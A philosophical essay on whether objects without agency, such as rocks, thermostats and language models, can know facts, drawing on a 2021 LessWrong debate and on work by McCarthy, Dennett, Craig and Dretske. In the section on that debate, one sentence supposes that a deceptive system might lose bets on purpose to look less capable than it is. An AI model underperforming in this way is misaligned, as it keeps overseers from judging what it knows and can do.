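# Can a Rock Know a Fact? Non-Agents, Agency and the Concept of Knowledge

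## The dispute over the rock, and what "know" and "agent" mean

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and how it differs from opinion or a lucky guess. Most of its examples concern people, and objects usually appear only as things that people know about. Yet many objects carry information. A railway timetable lists more departures than any passenger could recite, and a tree's rings record its age. Does any such object know something? If not, what does it lack?

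A common suggestion is that a rock knows nothing because it lacks agency. An agent, such as a person, is roughly something that chooses what it does based on how things are, in order to achieve some goal. But it is less obvious than it seems that rocks know nothing, or that their lack of agency is the reason.

### The exchange of 2021

In May 2021, Alex Flint, an independent researcher, posted *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Flint (2021) asked readers to picture a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what would make that claim true at the level of physics, and wanted an answer that did not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic term. The practical aim was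 to look inside a machine-learning system and tell whether it had picked up more knowledge than its makers expected.

One candidate definition of knowledge was mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Flint rejected it with a counterexample. Light bounces off the Earth, strikes a rock in orbit and leaves tiny traces on the rock's surface. Over time, the rock comes to have an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. Flint considered it obvious that this is not knowledge.

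A commenter who goes by duck_master disagreed, replying that for facts about the world, mutual information is basically the right definition and the rock does know. Someone who examined the rock as a quantum object for long enough could read off human affairs, how the rock formed, and the exact sequence of its chips and scratches. Someone who could examine only its large-scale features would learn its rough composition and biggest fractures. On this view, what the rock knows depends on the level of detail at which one describes it.

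duck_master's test is what a person would know after studying the rock, so the knower in this argument is the examiner. The test shows that the information is in the rock, which Flint never denied, but it gives no separate reason to call the rock a knower too.

duck_master used a different standard for abstract facts. Under it, an agent, or something enough like one, knows an abstract fact if it states the fact when asked or would bet on it at very long odds. By that test, duck_master knew that 1 + 1 = 2 but did not know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers and an open problem at the time, is true. duck_master had "basically no intuition whatsoever" about what it would be for a rock to know whether the hypothesis is true, false or undecidable from the standard axioms of mathematics, but guessed that a rock knows the answer if and only if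 it has a proof physically inscribed on it.

Intuition gives no clear answer about the carved proof because the case brings in two standards for knowledge. A rock cannot answer a question or take a bet, so it fails the standard for abstract facts whatever is carved on it. But the carving leads us back to the other standard, under which a thing knows whatever a reader could learn from it.

Flint granted that one could extract knowledge of human affairs from the rock, but wanted a definition that would help identify systems to worry about. A robot vacuum cleaner that has recorded some videos of the people in the house is a minor concern, but its owner might well switch it off if it had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. Yet the videos may already contain all the data needed to derive that knowledge. Flint therefore reserved "knowledge" for what is both informative and action-ready,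 meaning that a system could act on it in its current form, and conceded that this might stretch the ordinary use of the word. Betting would not reliably show what a system knows if the system might be deceptive, since it could lose money now in order to look stupid.

duck_master came back with a single definition: a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it, and the knowledge is actionable if an agent with access to the representation could easily act on the fact. Flint doubted that simplicity could do so much work. Notches on a piece of wood that track the moon over many nights are a very simple representation, but they do not offer what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does. Meanwhile another commenter, TAG, wanted to know how knowledge could ever be absent if it is just mutual information. Knowledge of a particular fact can be absent, duck_master answered,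 though knowledge as a whole cannot. "So rocks have non zero knowledge?" TAG asked. Nobody replied.

### Knowing that something is so

The English word "know" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the usual division with knowing one's friends, knowing that Turin is in Italy, and knowing how to play the piano. The dispute over the rock is about knowing that something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge.

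Knowing how to do something at least appears to differ from knowing that something is so. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, and most philosophers long agreed. Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. As they describe the traditional picture, knowing that something is so is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. A rock seems a poor candidate for the thinker in that relation.

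The debate over knowing how has also produced a distinction between evidence and guidance that fits the rock well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a tree's rings are evidence of its age, but that its age does not guide them the way a swimmer's know-how guides the strokes. The marks on the orbiting rock are likewise evidence of what happened on Earth, but they do not guide anything the rock does.

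Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge of people and things from knowledge of truths in 1912, and epistemologists have mostly neglected the former since. Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, argues that this was a mistake and that there is one general kind of knowledge, which a person can have of a city, a colour or a fact. In each case, some part of reality is revealed to the person, who becomes better able to deal with it as a result, for example by recognising the colour again. The rock still knows nothing on this account, because the light that strikes it gives it no such ability.

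Propositional knowledge is factive: if someone knows that p, then p is true. Hillary Clinton did not win the 2016 US presidential election, so nobody knows that she won. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which also reports Hazlett's argument that "know" is not factive, because people say things like "Many people knew that Clinton would win." Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration, and it is hard to disagree with them. Factivity rules out the crude view that an object knows whatever is written on it. Last year's timetable still lists the 9.15, but if the 9.15 no longer runs, the timetable cannot know that it does.

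What else does knowledge take, besides truth? The traditional answer is belief and justification. On this analysis someone knows a proposition exactly when three conditions hold:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person has a justification for that belief.

Belief here means something close to being sure, so finding p fairly likely does not count. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If someone is certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, their belief was true but they did not know how the coin would land.

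Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. For example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. No revised analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

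Gettier's problem hardly matters for the rock, which fails the second condition, belief, before the question of its evidence arises. Loosening the analysis does not readily change this. Some philosophers recognise a lightweight sense of "know" in which true belief suffices, as when a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and counts the right answers, but even this sense requires belief. Colin Radford argued that knowledge does not require belief, and described a quiz contestant who correctly dates the death of Queen Elizabeth to 1603 but takes the answer for a guess. Unlike a rock, though, the contestant had learned the date and retained it, which is why anyone is tempted to call this knowledge. It also doesn't help to stop analysing knowledge into parts. Nagel (2020), drawing on Timothy Williamson's work, proposes that knowledge is simply a factive mental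 state, which still requires a mind.

This is roughly what disappointed Flint about the philosophical literature. It all seemed to start from a subject who has beliefs, whereas Flint wanted to start from a physical system and find the knowledge in it, if there was any. The complaint is fair to much of the field, but not all of it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts with signals whose properties depend in a lawful way on conditions at a source, and treats the information they carry as perfectly objective. Perceptual knowledge comes in later, as an internal state whose content corresponds to the information that produced it. Whether a rock has any state like that is then a sensible question, and although the answer may well be no, it requires an argument.

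### What counts as an agent

"Agent" is no easier to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that in a very broad sense agents are almost everywhere, because anything that changes something else can count as acting on it. In this sense the orbiting rock is an agent too, because it pulls on the Earth. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly. On the conception that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. According to the usual theory, a being acts intentionally when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way.

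Neither sense helps much in asking whether a knower must be an agent. The broad sense counts the rock as an agent. The standard theory defines agency partly in terms of belief, so some connection between agency and knowledge would follow by definition. The theory may also be little help with insects, a case we would like it to decide. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

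A better, minimal definition is that an agent is a system that selects what it does in light of how things are and in pursuit of some end. Anything else is a non-agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates roughly where the line falls by contrasting fire burning a log with ants building a nest. The ants act in a sense in which the fire does not. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for what a long list of rival definitions had in common and reached a similar minimum, a system that does something by itself, in a particular environment, according to goals or norms.

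Their full definition requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help, to be the source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by norms in a way that helps it continue to exist. Bacteria meet these conditions, but a robot whose unity and goals exist only from its designer's point of view does not. Harry Frankfurt required more of persons, who must not only have desires but also want to have some of them and not others. Other writers require less. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. Martinelli (2023), in *Toward a general model of agency*, likewise objects that purposefulness and consciousness are too much to require if the concept is to cover non-human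 agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most definitions of agency use words such as "goal" and "action" that need defining themselves. The words "selects" and "end" in the minimal definition are open to the same objection. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, but the definition doesn't settle whether a warm room is the thermostat's end or only its owner's.

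### Nine test cases

The candidate criteria for knowledge come apart when one applies them to the same few cases:

- **The rock in orbit** bears microscopic traces of events on Earth, which nobody reads.
- **The inscribed rock** has a sentence, a map or a proof carved into its surface.
- **The timetable** gives the departures from a station, correctly or not, to anyone who can read it.
- **The video recorder** stores everything its camera picks up and builds no model from it.
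- **The thermometer** has a reading that varies with the temperature, and controls nothing.
- **The thermostat** responds to the temperature too, and switches the heating on and off.
- **The insect** finds its way to food and back by what it senses, though whether it has beliefs is a matter of dispute.
- **The person who cannot move** is awake and thinking but has no way to act on the world.
- **The language model** is a program trained on text that answers questions and, with the right tools attached, carries out tasks.

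A thermostat is little more than a thermometer with a switch, so anyone who credits only the thermostat with knowledge is making that knowledge depend heavily on the switch. The person who cannot move is an awkward case for the view that knowledge requires the ability to act.

### Three questions under one name

People who disagree about these cases may not be answering the same question. Some are asking whether a competent English speaker would say that the rock knows something and mean it literally. Usage settles that, so far as anything does. Others are asking whether there is a physical difference between knowers and everything else, whatever anyone calls it. Flint put this second question to a commenter named Chris_Leong, who held that particles represent knowledge only relative to some frame of interpretation. Flint asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary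 rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

Which difference matters also depends on the purpose. A passenger reading a timetable cares whether it is accurate and legible, not whether it has a mind, while the owner of the robot vacuum has other concerns. Philosophers also conflate some of these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many who propose analyses of knowledge never make clear whether they mean to describe the concept of knowledge or knowledge itself.

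The 2021 thread moves between all three, sometimes within a single comment. Flint considered a ship whose crew maps a coastline and then sinks with the map before anyone can use it. One reader said that the ship had merely acquired information. Flint replied that it would be natural to say the ship had knowledge and that the knowledge was lost. This is an appeal to usage, which need not settle a definition designed to pick out dangerous machines. Flint also made a stronger argument from the purpose of the definition, which was that a vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built a model of human psychology is a cause for concern whether or not it ever acts on the model.

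## What people mean when they say that an object knows

If someone said of a rock in the rain, "The rock knows that it is raining," most listeners would find the sentence odd. It might be false, nonsensical, or a figure of speech. It might also be true but surprising, which is roughly what duck_master thought.

If it is nonsense to say that the rock knows something, it seems to be nonsense to say that it doesn't. In that case, Flint would have been no more entitled to deny that the rock has knowledge than duck_master was to assert it.

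### A stone thinking about Vienna

Philosophers have argued over a very similar sentence, "This stone is now thinking about Vienna," since the early twentieth century. Carnap (1937) recalled in *Testability and Meaning* that members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to keep metaphysics out of science, used to call the sentence meaningless rather than false. By 1937 Carnap preferred to count it as false and its negation as true. He thought the Circle had mistakenly presented a decision about how to build a language for science as a fact, when such a decision can be more or less convenient but not right or wrong.

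W. V. Quine discussed Carnap's sentence about the stone in 1960 and also preferred to call it false. He thought the opposite view was, at least sometimes, "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences" (quoted in Ofra Magidor's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Category Mistakes*). Nobody wants to exclude false arithmetic from the language for being absurd, so Quine saw little benefit in excluding the sentence about the stone. Calling it false also avoids having to work out which descriptions suit which kinds of thing.

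Carnap and Quine were designing languages for science, though, so their choices don't tell us what an English speaker means by the sentence about the rain. For that we need the wider debate about category mistakes, sentences such as "The number two is blue" or "Saturday is in bed." Gilbert Ryle coined the term, but no definition of it is generally accepted, so Magidor identifies these sentences by example and asks why they are so strange.

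In 1965 Noam Chomsky proposed that grammar marks nouns as animate or inanimate and that some verbs accept only animate subjects. If "know" is such a verb, "The rock knows that it is raining" is ungrammatical, like "Rides boy the on." But "duck_master said that the rock knows about human affairs" is good English, and "duck_master said that rides boy the on" is not.

Context also makes it hard to blame grammar for the oddness of saying that a rock knows something. "The thing in the garden knows that it is raining" sounds fine if the thing is a gardener and odd if it is a rock, but the sentence's grammar is the same in both cases.

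It can't gain or lose its meaning that way either, which is a problem for the traditional and still popular view that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. Defenders of that view also have to explain how a sentence made of meaningful parts can be meaningless. If a theory derives the meaning of "The gardener knows that it is raining" from the meanings of its parts, it will probably give the rock sentence a meaning too, unless a rule is added to prevent this.

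One could retreat a little and say that the sentence has a meaning but makes no claim when the subject is a rock. Or one could say that it makes a claim, but one that is neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson has an argument against claims of this last kind, which runs as follows for the rock:

1. Suppose that the claim that the rock knows is neither true nor false.
2. A claim is true if and only if things are as it says. This claim is not true, so the rock does not know.
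3. A claim is false if and only if things are not as it says. This claim is not false, so it is not the case that the rock does not know.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The argument is valid, so anyone who holds that a remark about a rock is neither true nor false must reject one of the principles about truth and falsity in steps 2 and 3. Some philosophers already do, because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." It would be strange to reject one only to avoid calling a remark about a rock false.

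Obvious falsity does not fully explain why "The rock knows that it is raining" sounds odd. The remark may be so obviously false that nobody could have a reason to make it, which is close to Quine's view. But "2 + 2 = 5" is also obviously false, and no one is tempted to call it meaningless. And if the remark is obviously false, its negation should be a dull truth, but "The rock does not know that it is raining" also sounds odd, because it suggests that the rock has missed something and that somebody might tell it.

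That suggestion points to a more promising explanation, presupposition. A speaker who says either "George stopped smoking" or "George hasn't stopped smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke, and both sentences are odd if everyone knows he never did. "Know" may likewise presuppose that its subject is capable of knowledge or ignorance. This would explain why the negated sentence about the rock is odd, and why "If rocks have minds, then this rock knows that it is raining" is less odd, since its first clause supplies that assumption.

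The presupposition cannot simply be that the subject is a person or an animal. Magidor imagines a mathematician who announces that polynomials can be prime, as numbers can, and then calls a particular polynomial prime. This sounds fine even to someone who had thought that only numbers could be prime. Someone could likewise announce that objects know things, as people do, and that this rock, for example, knows that it is raining. Listeners might think this false, but it would not baffle them.

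On this account, much of the oddness comes from what listeners already believe about rocks. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, and like an ordinary claim to everyone else. So the oddness of the rock sentence is poor evidence that rocks know nothing. If rocks can't know anything, the sentence is either false or has no truth value, depending on the version of the theory. But Flint and duck_master disagreed about whether rocks can know anything.

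Sections 281 to 284 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggest where the belief about rocks comes from. Wittgenstein held that we can say something has sensations, sees, or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. In his view, we might as well try to imagine a number having sensations as a stone, but the difficulty disappears when we look at a wriggling fly. He anticipated the objection that a pot can see and hear in a fairy tale, and answered that the pot in the story also talks.

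These remarks are mostly about sensation, but they apply quite well to knowledge. A rock gets wet when it rains but otherwise does nothing differently, so it has no behaviour that we could describe with the word "know". This argument will not satisfy someone who thinks that a thing could have knowledge without any way of showing it. Wittgenstein himself considered a related case, in which a person in terrible pain turns to stone while the pain lasts, and questioned what it would mean for the stone to have the pain.

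### Thermostats with beliefs

People readily say that machines know things. A customer may complain that the cash machine won't pay out because it knows the account is empty. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defended such remarks in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

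McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and a goal to a thermostat, though he admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people. He gave it exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. Even if this description is legitimate, it is not very useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it.

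To decide which beliefs a machine has, McCarthy imagined a complete scheme, B(s, p), which specifies whether the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. The sentences need not be written inside the machine. One judges the scheme as a whole. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, be reasonably consistent, and change in sensible ways as information comes in. Together with some goals, they should make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational. If two schemes account equally well for the machine's behaviour and the changes in its internal state, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

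The preference for fewer beliefs is supposed to ensure that stones that neither change nor behave are assigned no beliefs. But real rocks do change. The rock in the rain grows dark and cool, and the rock in orbit keeps acquiring new traces. Someone could propose that a wet rock believes it is raining and a dry rock believes it is not. This scheme is short and consistent, and the beliefs change with the surroundings, but it is weak because the rock has no behaviour for beliefs and goals to explain.

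McCarthy's definition of legitimacy gives the same result more directly. If someone tells us that Anna knows it is raining, we learn that she will probably take an umbrella and that she will say yes if we ask her, whereas from the same statement about the rock we learn at most that the rock is wet.

In two other examples, McCarthy was more willing to say that an object knows something. In one, somebody has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help a person fix it. He justified this by saying that we may describe the thermostat as part of a broken control system and not just as a collection of parts. The rock in the rain is not a broken version of anything, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

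The inscribed rock has a stronger claim to knowledge. McCarthy observed that a program for planning trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and would also need some way to treat the information in books, "perhaps by ascribing to them a passive form of knowledge". If books have passive knowledge, so do the timetable and a rock with an accurate map carved on it. But McCarthy did not develop the idea, and it is hard to see what it adds to saying that a book contains information a reader can use.

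McCarthy approved of only some mental descriptions of machines. His popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) calls a person silly for shouting "This terminal hates me!" and hitting it. But it defends the makers of an electric blanket, whose instructions warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot. McCarthy thought they could have dropped the quotation marks. His rule was that we should describe things in human terms when we could not say the same thing as conveniently in another way. By this rule, we have no reason to say that a rock knows it is wet, because "the rock is wet" is already convenient.

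### Predicting a lectern

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher with similar views, distinguished three ways to understand a system and predict its behaviour, which *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* summarises. In the physical stance, one predicts what an alarm clock will do from its springs and gears. In the design stance, one ignores the gears and predicts that it will ring at the time set, because that is what alarm clocks are for. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do what it thinks will get it what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted well in this last way is a believer in the fullest sense.

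This seems to let in too much. Dennett himself raised the case of a lectern in a lecture hall. If we said that the lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answered that attributing these beliefs gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew that lecterns stay where people put them. The same is true of the rock, whether in the rain or in orbit. We can use physics to predict where it will go, and attributing beliefs to it about the weather or human affairs does not improve the prediction.

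It is less clear that the thermostat passes. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed what he called a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory cues, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. We can bring these cases together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A single thermostat has one simple mechanism that covers everything it does, so there are no separate cases for talk of its beliefs to bring together.

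McCarthy provides a reply to Bennett by pointing out that thermostats measure temperature in many ways, but the three beliefs stay the same when the mechanism changes. Talk of beliefs therefore unifies thermostats that work differently. Rocks also get wet in various ways, but talk of beliefs is not needed to unify them, because the word "wet" already covers what wet rocks have in common.

Carrie Figdor defended literal use on different grounds in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argued that when biologists write that fruit flies decide, plants choose and neurons anticipate, the words are literal and refer to the same capacities as they do in humans. Many philosophers instead treat this language as metaphor, or as technical usage without the psychological meaning. Part of Figdor's case is that scientists find the same mathematical models useful for humans and nonhumans. In one family of models,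 for example, a decision is a process in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and researchers have applied such models to people and to flies.

Figdor's view does not imply that psychological words apply to everything, because scientists first have to find that a model of the human capacity extends to the new case. Nobody has found this for rocks. Still, a shared model may not be enough. A carving on a rock might weather away along much the same curve as a human memory fades, but it would not follow that the rock forgets. The model has to capture what matters about the capacity, and people disagree about what matters for knowledge.

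### What ordinary speakers accept

Experiments can show which of these descriptions people accept. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about a company on a scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". People found it natural to say that the company believed its profits would rise or intended to release a new product, but much stranger to say that it was experiencing great joy. So people do not seem to require that something have feelings, or a single body, before they say it has beliefs.

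But a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. When a waiter says that the ham sandwich left without paying, the other waiters understand that a customer did. To learn what "know" literally means, an experimenter has to separate literal from non-literal uses. Bricker's *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state* cites experiments in which both laypeople and academics outside philosophy were quite willing to attribute knowledge of falsehoods, even after the experimenters controlled for non-literal uses of "knows". Anyone who relies on ordinary usage to deny that rocks know things may therefore find that it also conflicts with the rule that what is known must be true.

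Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) studied what people do as well as what they say. They had 410 participants rate the mental capacities of a language model and then make a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Participants were more likely to take the advice if they credited the model with more intelligence, such as an ability to reason and plan, but not if they credited it with more consciousness. Those who gave it higher ratings for experience, which includes emotions, tended to take less of its advice.

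The correlation suggests that when people need an answer, they care more about whether a source can think well than about whether it can feel. But intelligence is not the same as knowledge, and the correlation does not show that people took the advice because they thought the model was intelligent.

### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig began by asking why people would have a concept of knowledge, rather than by listing conditions for knowledge. Any community needs true beliefs about its surroundings, and its members can learn a great deal from one another, but only if they can tell whom to ask. Craig proposed that the concept of knowledge arose as a way to mark good informants. A good informant on a question is likely to be right about it, is available to be asked, and shows some recognisable sign of being likely to be right.

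Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, from which people can work things out. The rings of a tree are a source of information about its age, but the tree does not tell anyone how old it is. People can be sources too. If a guest arrives in a dripping coat, we can infer that it is raining before the guest speaks, and we could infer the same from the coat alone. If we ask the guest about the weather and get an answer, we are treating the guest as an informant.

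Craig's distinction predicts our reluctance to say that a rock knows something. We can learn from the wet rock, as from the wet coat, that it is raining, but we have to work it out ourselves, and with the rock in orbit that would take a vast amount of work. If the word "know" exists to mark those we can ask, we never had a reason to apply it to rocks. The distinction also explains why we are more tempted to say that a timetable knows something. Someone wrote it to answer passengers' questions, so reading it feels a little like asking someone.

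Why would a community that needs true beliefs care so much about being told things? A thermometer is usually a better guide to the temperature than a neighbour, so if the concept of knowledge is meant to help people find reliable information, it should apply to good thermometers too. Craig's answer was that informants can cooperate. A neighbour who understands why you are asking can tell you something you did not think to ask about, such as that the bridge is out. This advantage seems to be a reason to value informants, but not obviously a reason to deny that anything else knows.

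Some people know things but would make terrible informants. A thief knows where the stolen money is and will never say, and a hermit may know things that nobody will ever ask about. Craig accounted for such people by supposing that the concept of knowledge gradually became independent of any particular inquirer's needs. On his account, we first applied it to people we could ask here and now, and later to anyone whom someone might want to ask in some circumstances, whether or not they would cooperate. But if the concept covers the silent thief, Craig needs to explain why it does not also cover the rock. The obvious reason is that the thief has a belief about where the money is and could reveal it, while the rock has only traces to reveal. That may well be right, but it relies on a difference between having a belief and carrying a trace, which the purpose of the concept does not explain.

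## Knowledge as correlation with the world

Craig's account relied on a difference between having a belief and carrying a trace. Other accounts start from the trace. We can learn about the rain from a wet rock because the two are correlated, meaning that the rock's state depends on the weather in a way that lets us infer one from the other. Correlations exist whether or not anybody notices them. If knowledge is a kind of correlation, a rock may well have knowledge without having a mind.

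The simplest account of this kind equates knowledge with mutual information, as duck_master did for facts about the world. Dretske and several computer scientists proposed stricter rules.

### Measuring correlation in bits

The measure comes from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something before we look. If X has possible outcomes x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

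H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we would need to find out what happened. For n equally likely outcomes, it is log₂ n bits, so a fair coin has 1 bit, a fair die has about 2.6, and a coin with heads on both sides has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits we save by looking at something else first:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

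In *The accumulation of knowledge*, the series of posts introduced by the orbiting rock example, Flint (2021) tested this measure on a computer in a sealed container. The computer uses a camera to look for a certain object and stores the object's location in memory. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Its location then has 3 bits of entropy, and so does the memory, which could end up in any of eight states. Together they have only 3 bits, because the location determines what the memory contains. The mutual information is therefore 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits.

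To find this number, we would have to set up the container many times, with the object in different places, and see how the memory varied. But we would not need to know how the computer encodes locations, or even that it is a computer, which suited Flint's purpose.

But the light that enters the camera also strikes the computer's casing, where it may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. If the imprint differs for each of the eight places, the casing also has 3 bits of mutual information with the object's location. By this measure, the casing knows where the object is just as well as the computer does.

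A real casing would be less reliable. Suppose that its imprint matches the object's location half the time and is otherwise random, with all eight places equally likely. The random imprints are sometimes right by luck, so the imprint matches the location with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Each of the other seven places has probability 1/16. The remaining uncertainty is

(9/16) log₂(16/9) + 7 × (1/16) log₂ 16 ≈ 2.22 bits

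so the casing has about 3 − 2.22 = 0.78 bits of mutual information with the location.

Mutual information measures how strongly two things are correlated, averaged over all the ways things could have turned out. Propositional knowledge is always knowledge that something in particular is so, and it is hard to say what the casing knows if those 0.78 bits are knowledge. Suppose that today the object is in place 2 and the imprint indicates place 5. The casing does not know that the object is in place 5, because it isn't there, and it would be bizarre to credit the casing with knowing that it is in place 2. But the mutual information is still 0.78 bits, because a single outcome doesn't change the average. Dretske made a similar complaint about communication theory. One can average the amount of information in the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting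 married, but one can't average the news itself.

Mutual information is also symmetric. If a computer's memory has 3 bits of information about an object's location, the location has 3 bits about the memory. Anyone who says that knowledge is just mutual information should therefore accept that the object's location knows what is in the memory.

### Dretske's rule

Dretske wanted to define what information a signal carries, as well as how much. He defined a signal r as carrying the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source.

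In the container example, the probability that the object is in place 5 is 1/8 before anyone looks, and 1 if the memory indicates place 5. The memory therefore carries the information that the object is there, and so does a casing whose imprint is always right. When the unreliable casing indicates place 5, the probability is only 9/16. That casing has 0.78 bits of information about the object's location, but it does not carry the information that the object is in any particular place.

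Dretske gave three reasons for requiring probability 1 rather than a lower threshold such as 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is red and the information that it is round, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that it is red and round, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, a lower threshold would violate what he called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A copy of a copy could lose the message even though each copy met the threshold relative to the one before. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is 0.94, but we can't know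 that it is red just from the contents of the bag.

The correlation must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its room because it would read differently if the room were warmer. It carries no information about a room in another house, even if both rooms happen to be the same temperature.

Suppose that frost has cracked a rock and the cracks happen to match the coastline of Norway. On Dretske's view, the cracks carry no information about Norway. Chloe Thompson, a reader of Flint's first post, proposed a measure that would count them as knowledge about Norway. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. The knowledge about x in a physical region r would be K(x) − K(x|r), or how much shorter the program can be if it has r to work from. This can be large even if r matches x by luck. Thompson saw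 this as an advantage, because we could say whether an inscribed rock from space contained knowledge without finding out how the inscription got there. Thompson soon had doubts about the proposal because it did not capture how hard the information is to use.

Dretske seems to be right, at least about knowledge. A person who guesses the outline of Norway doesn't know it, and it is hard to see why frost that matches the outline by chance would. Still, a map that was accurate by luck would be as useful to a sailor as any other accurate map, if the sailor had some reason to trust it.

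The obvious worry about Dretske's rule is that nothing has probability 1. The spring in a voltmeter might break, or a prankster might tamper with the needle. Dretske replied that measuring information always involves treating some conditions as fixed, which he called channel conditions. If the spring is in fact stable, the possibility that it will lose its stiffness doesn't count as noise, just as dust doesn't prevent a pocket from being empty. He admitted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but thought the same is true of our ordinary talk about knowledge.

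For Dretske, knowledge requires belief as well as information. Someone knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes or sustains their belief that s is F. He restricted this account to what people can perceive about a particular thing, such as that it is blue or moving. To explain how information can cause a belief, he imagined a friend who has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have been at the door, you don't know it, even though your friend is there, because the pattern that carried the information didn't cause your belief.

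This account avoids Gettier's problem because a person can have excellent evidence for something false, but nothing can carry the information that something false is so. It also explains why someone holding one of a million tickets in a fair lottery does not know that it will lose. The account doesn't require reasons or justification, so it allows a frog to know things, but it does require belief, which the computer's casing lacks.

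### What a wire knows

Computer scientists arrived at a similar idea that doesn't require belief. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the usual view in artificial intelligence at the time, that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or encodes other sentences that imply it. Rosenschein contrasted this with the situated-automata approach, which looks at how the machine's state is related to the state of its environment over time, whether or not the machine contains any sentences.

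Fagin, Halpern and Vardi formalized this approach in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986). A system has several components, each in some local state. A global state consists of the environment's state and the local states of all the components. A component knows p in a global state s if and only if p is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state as in s.

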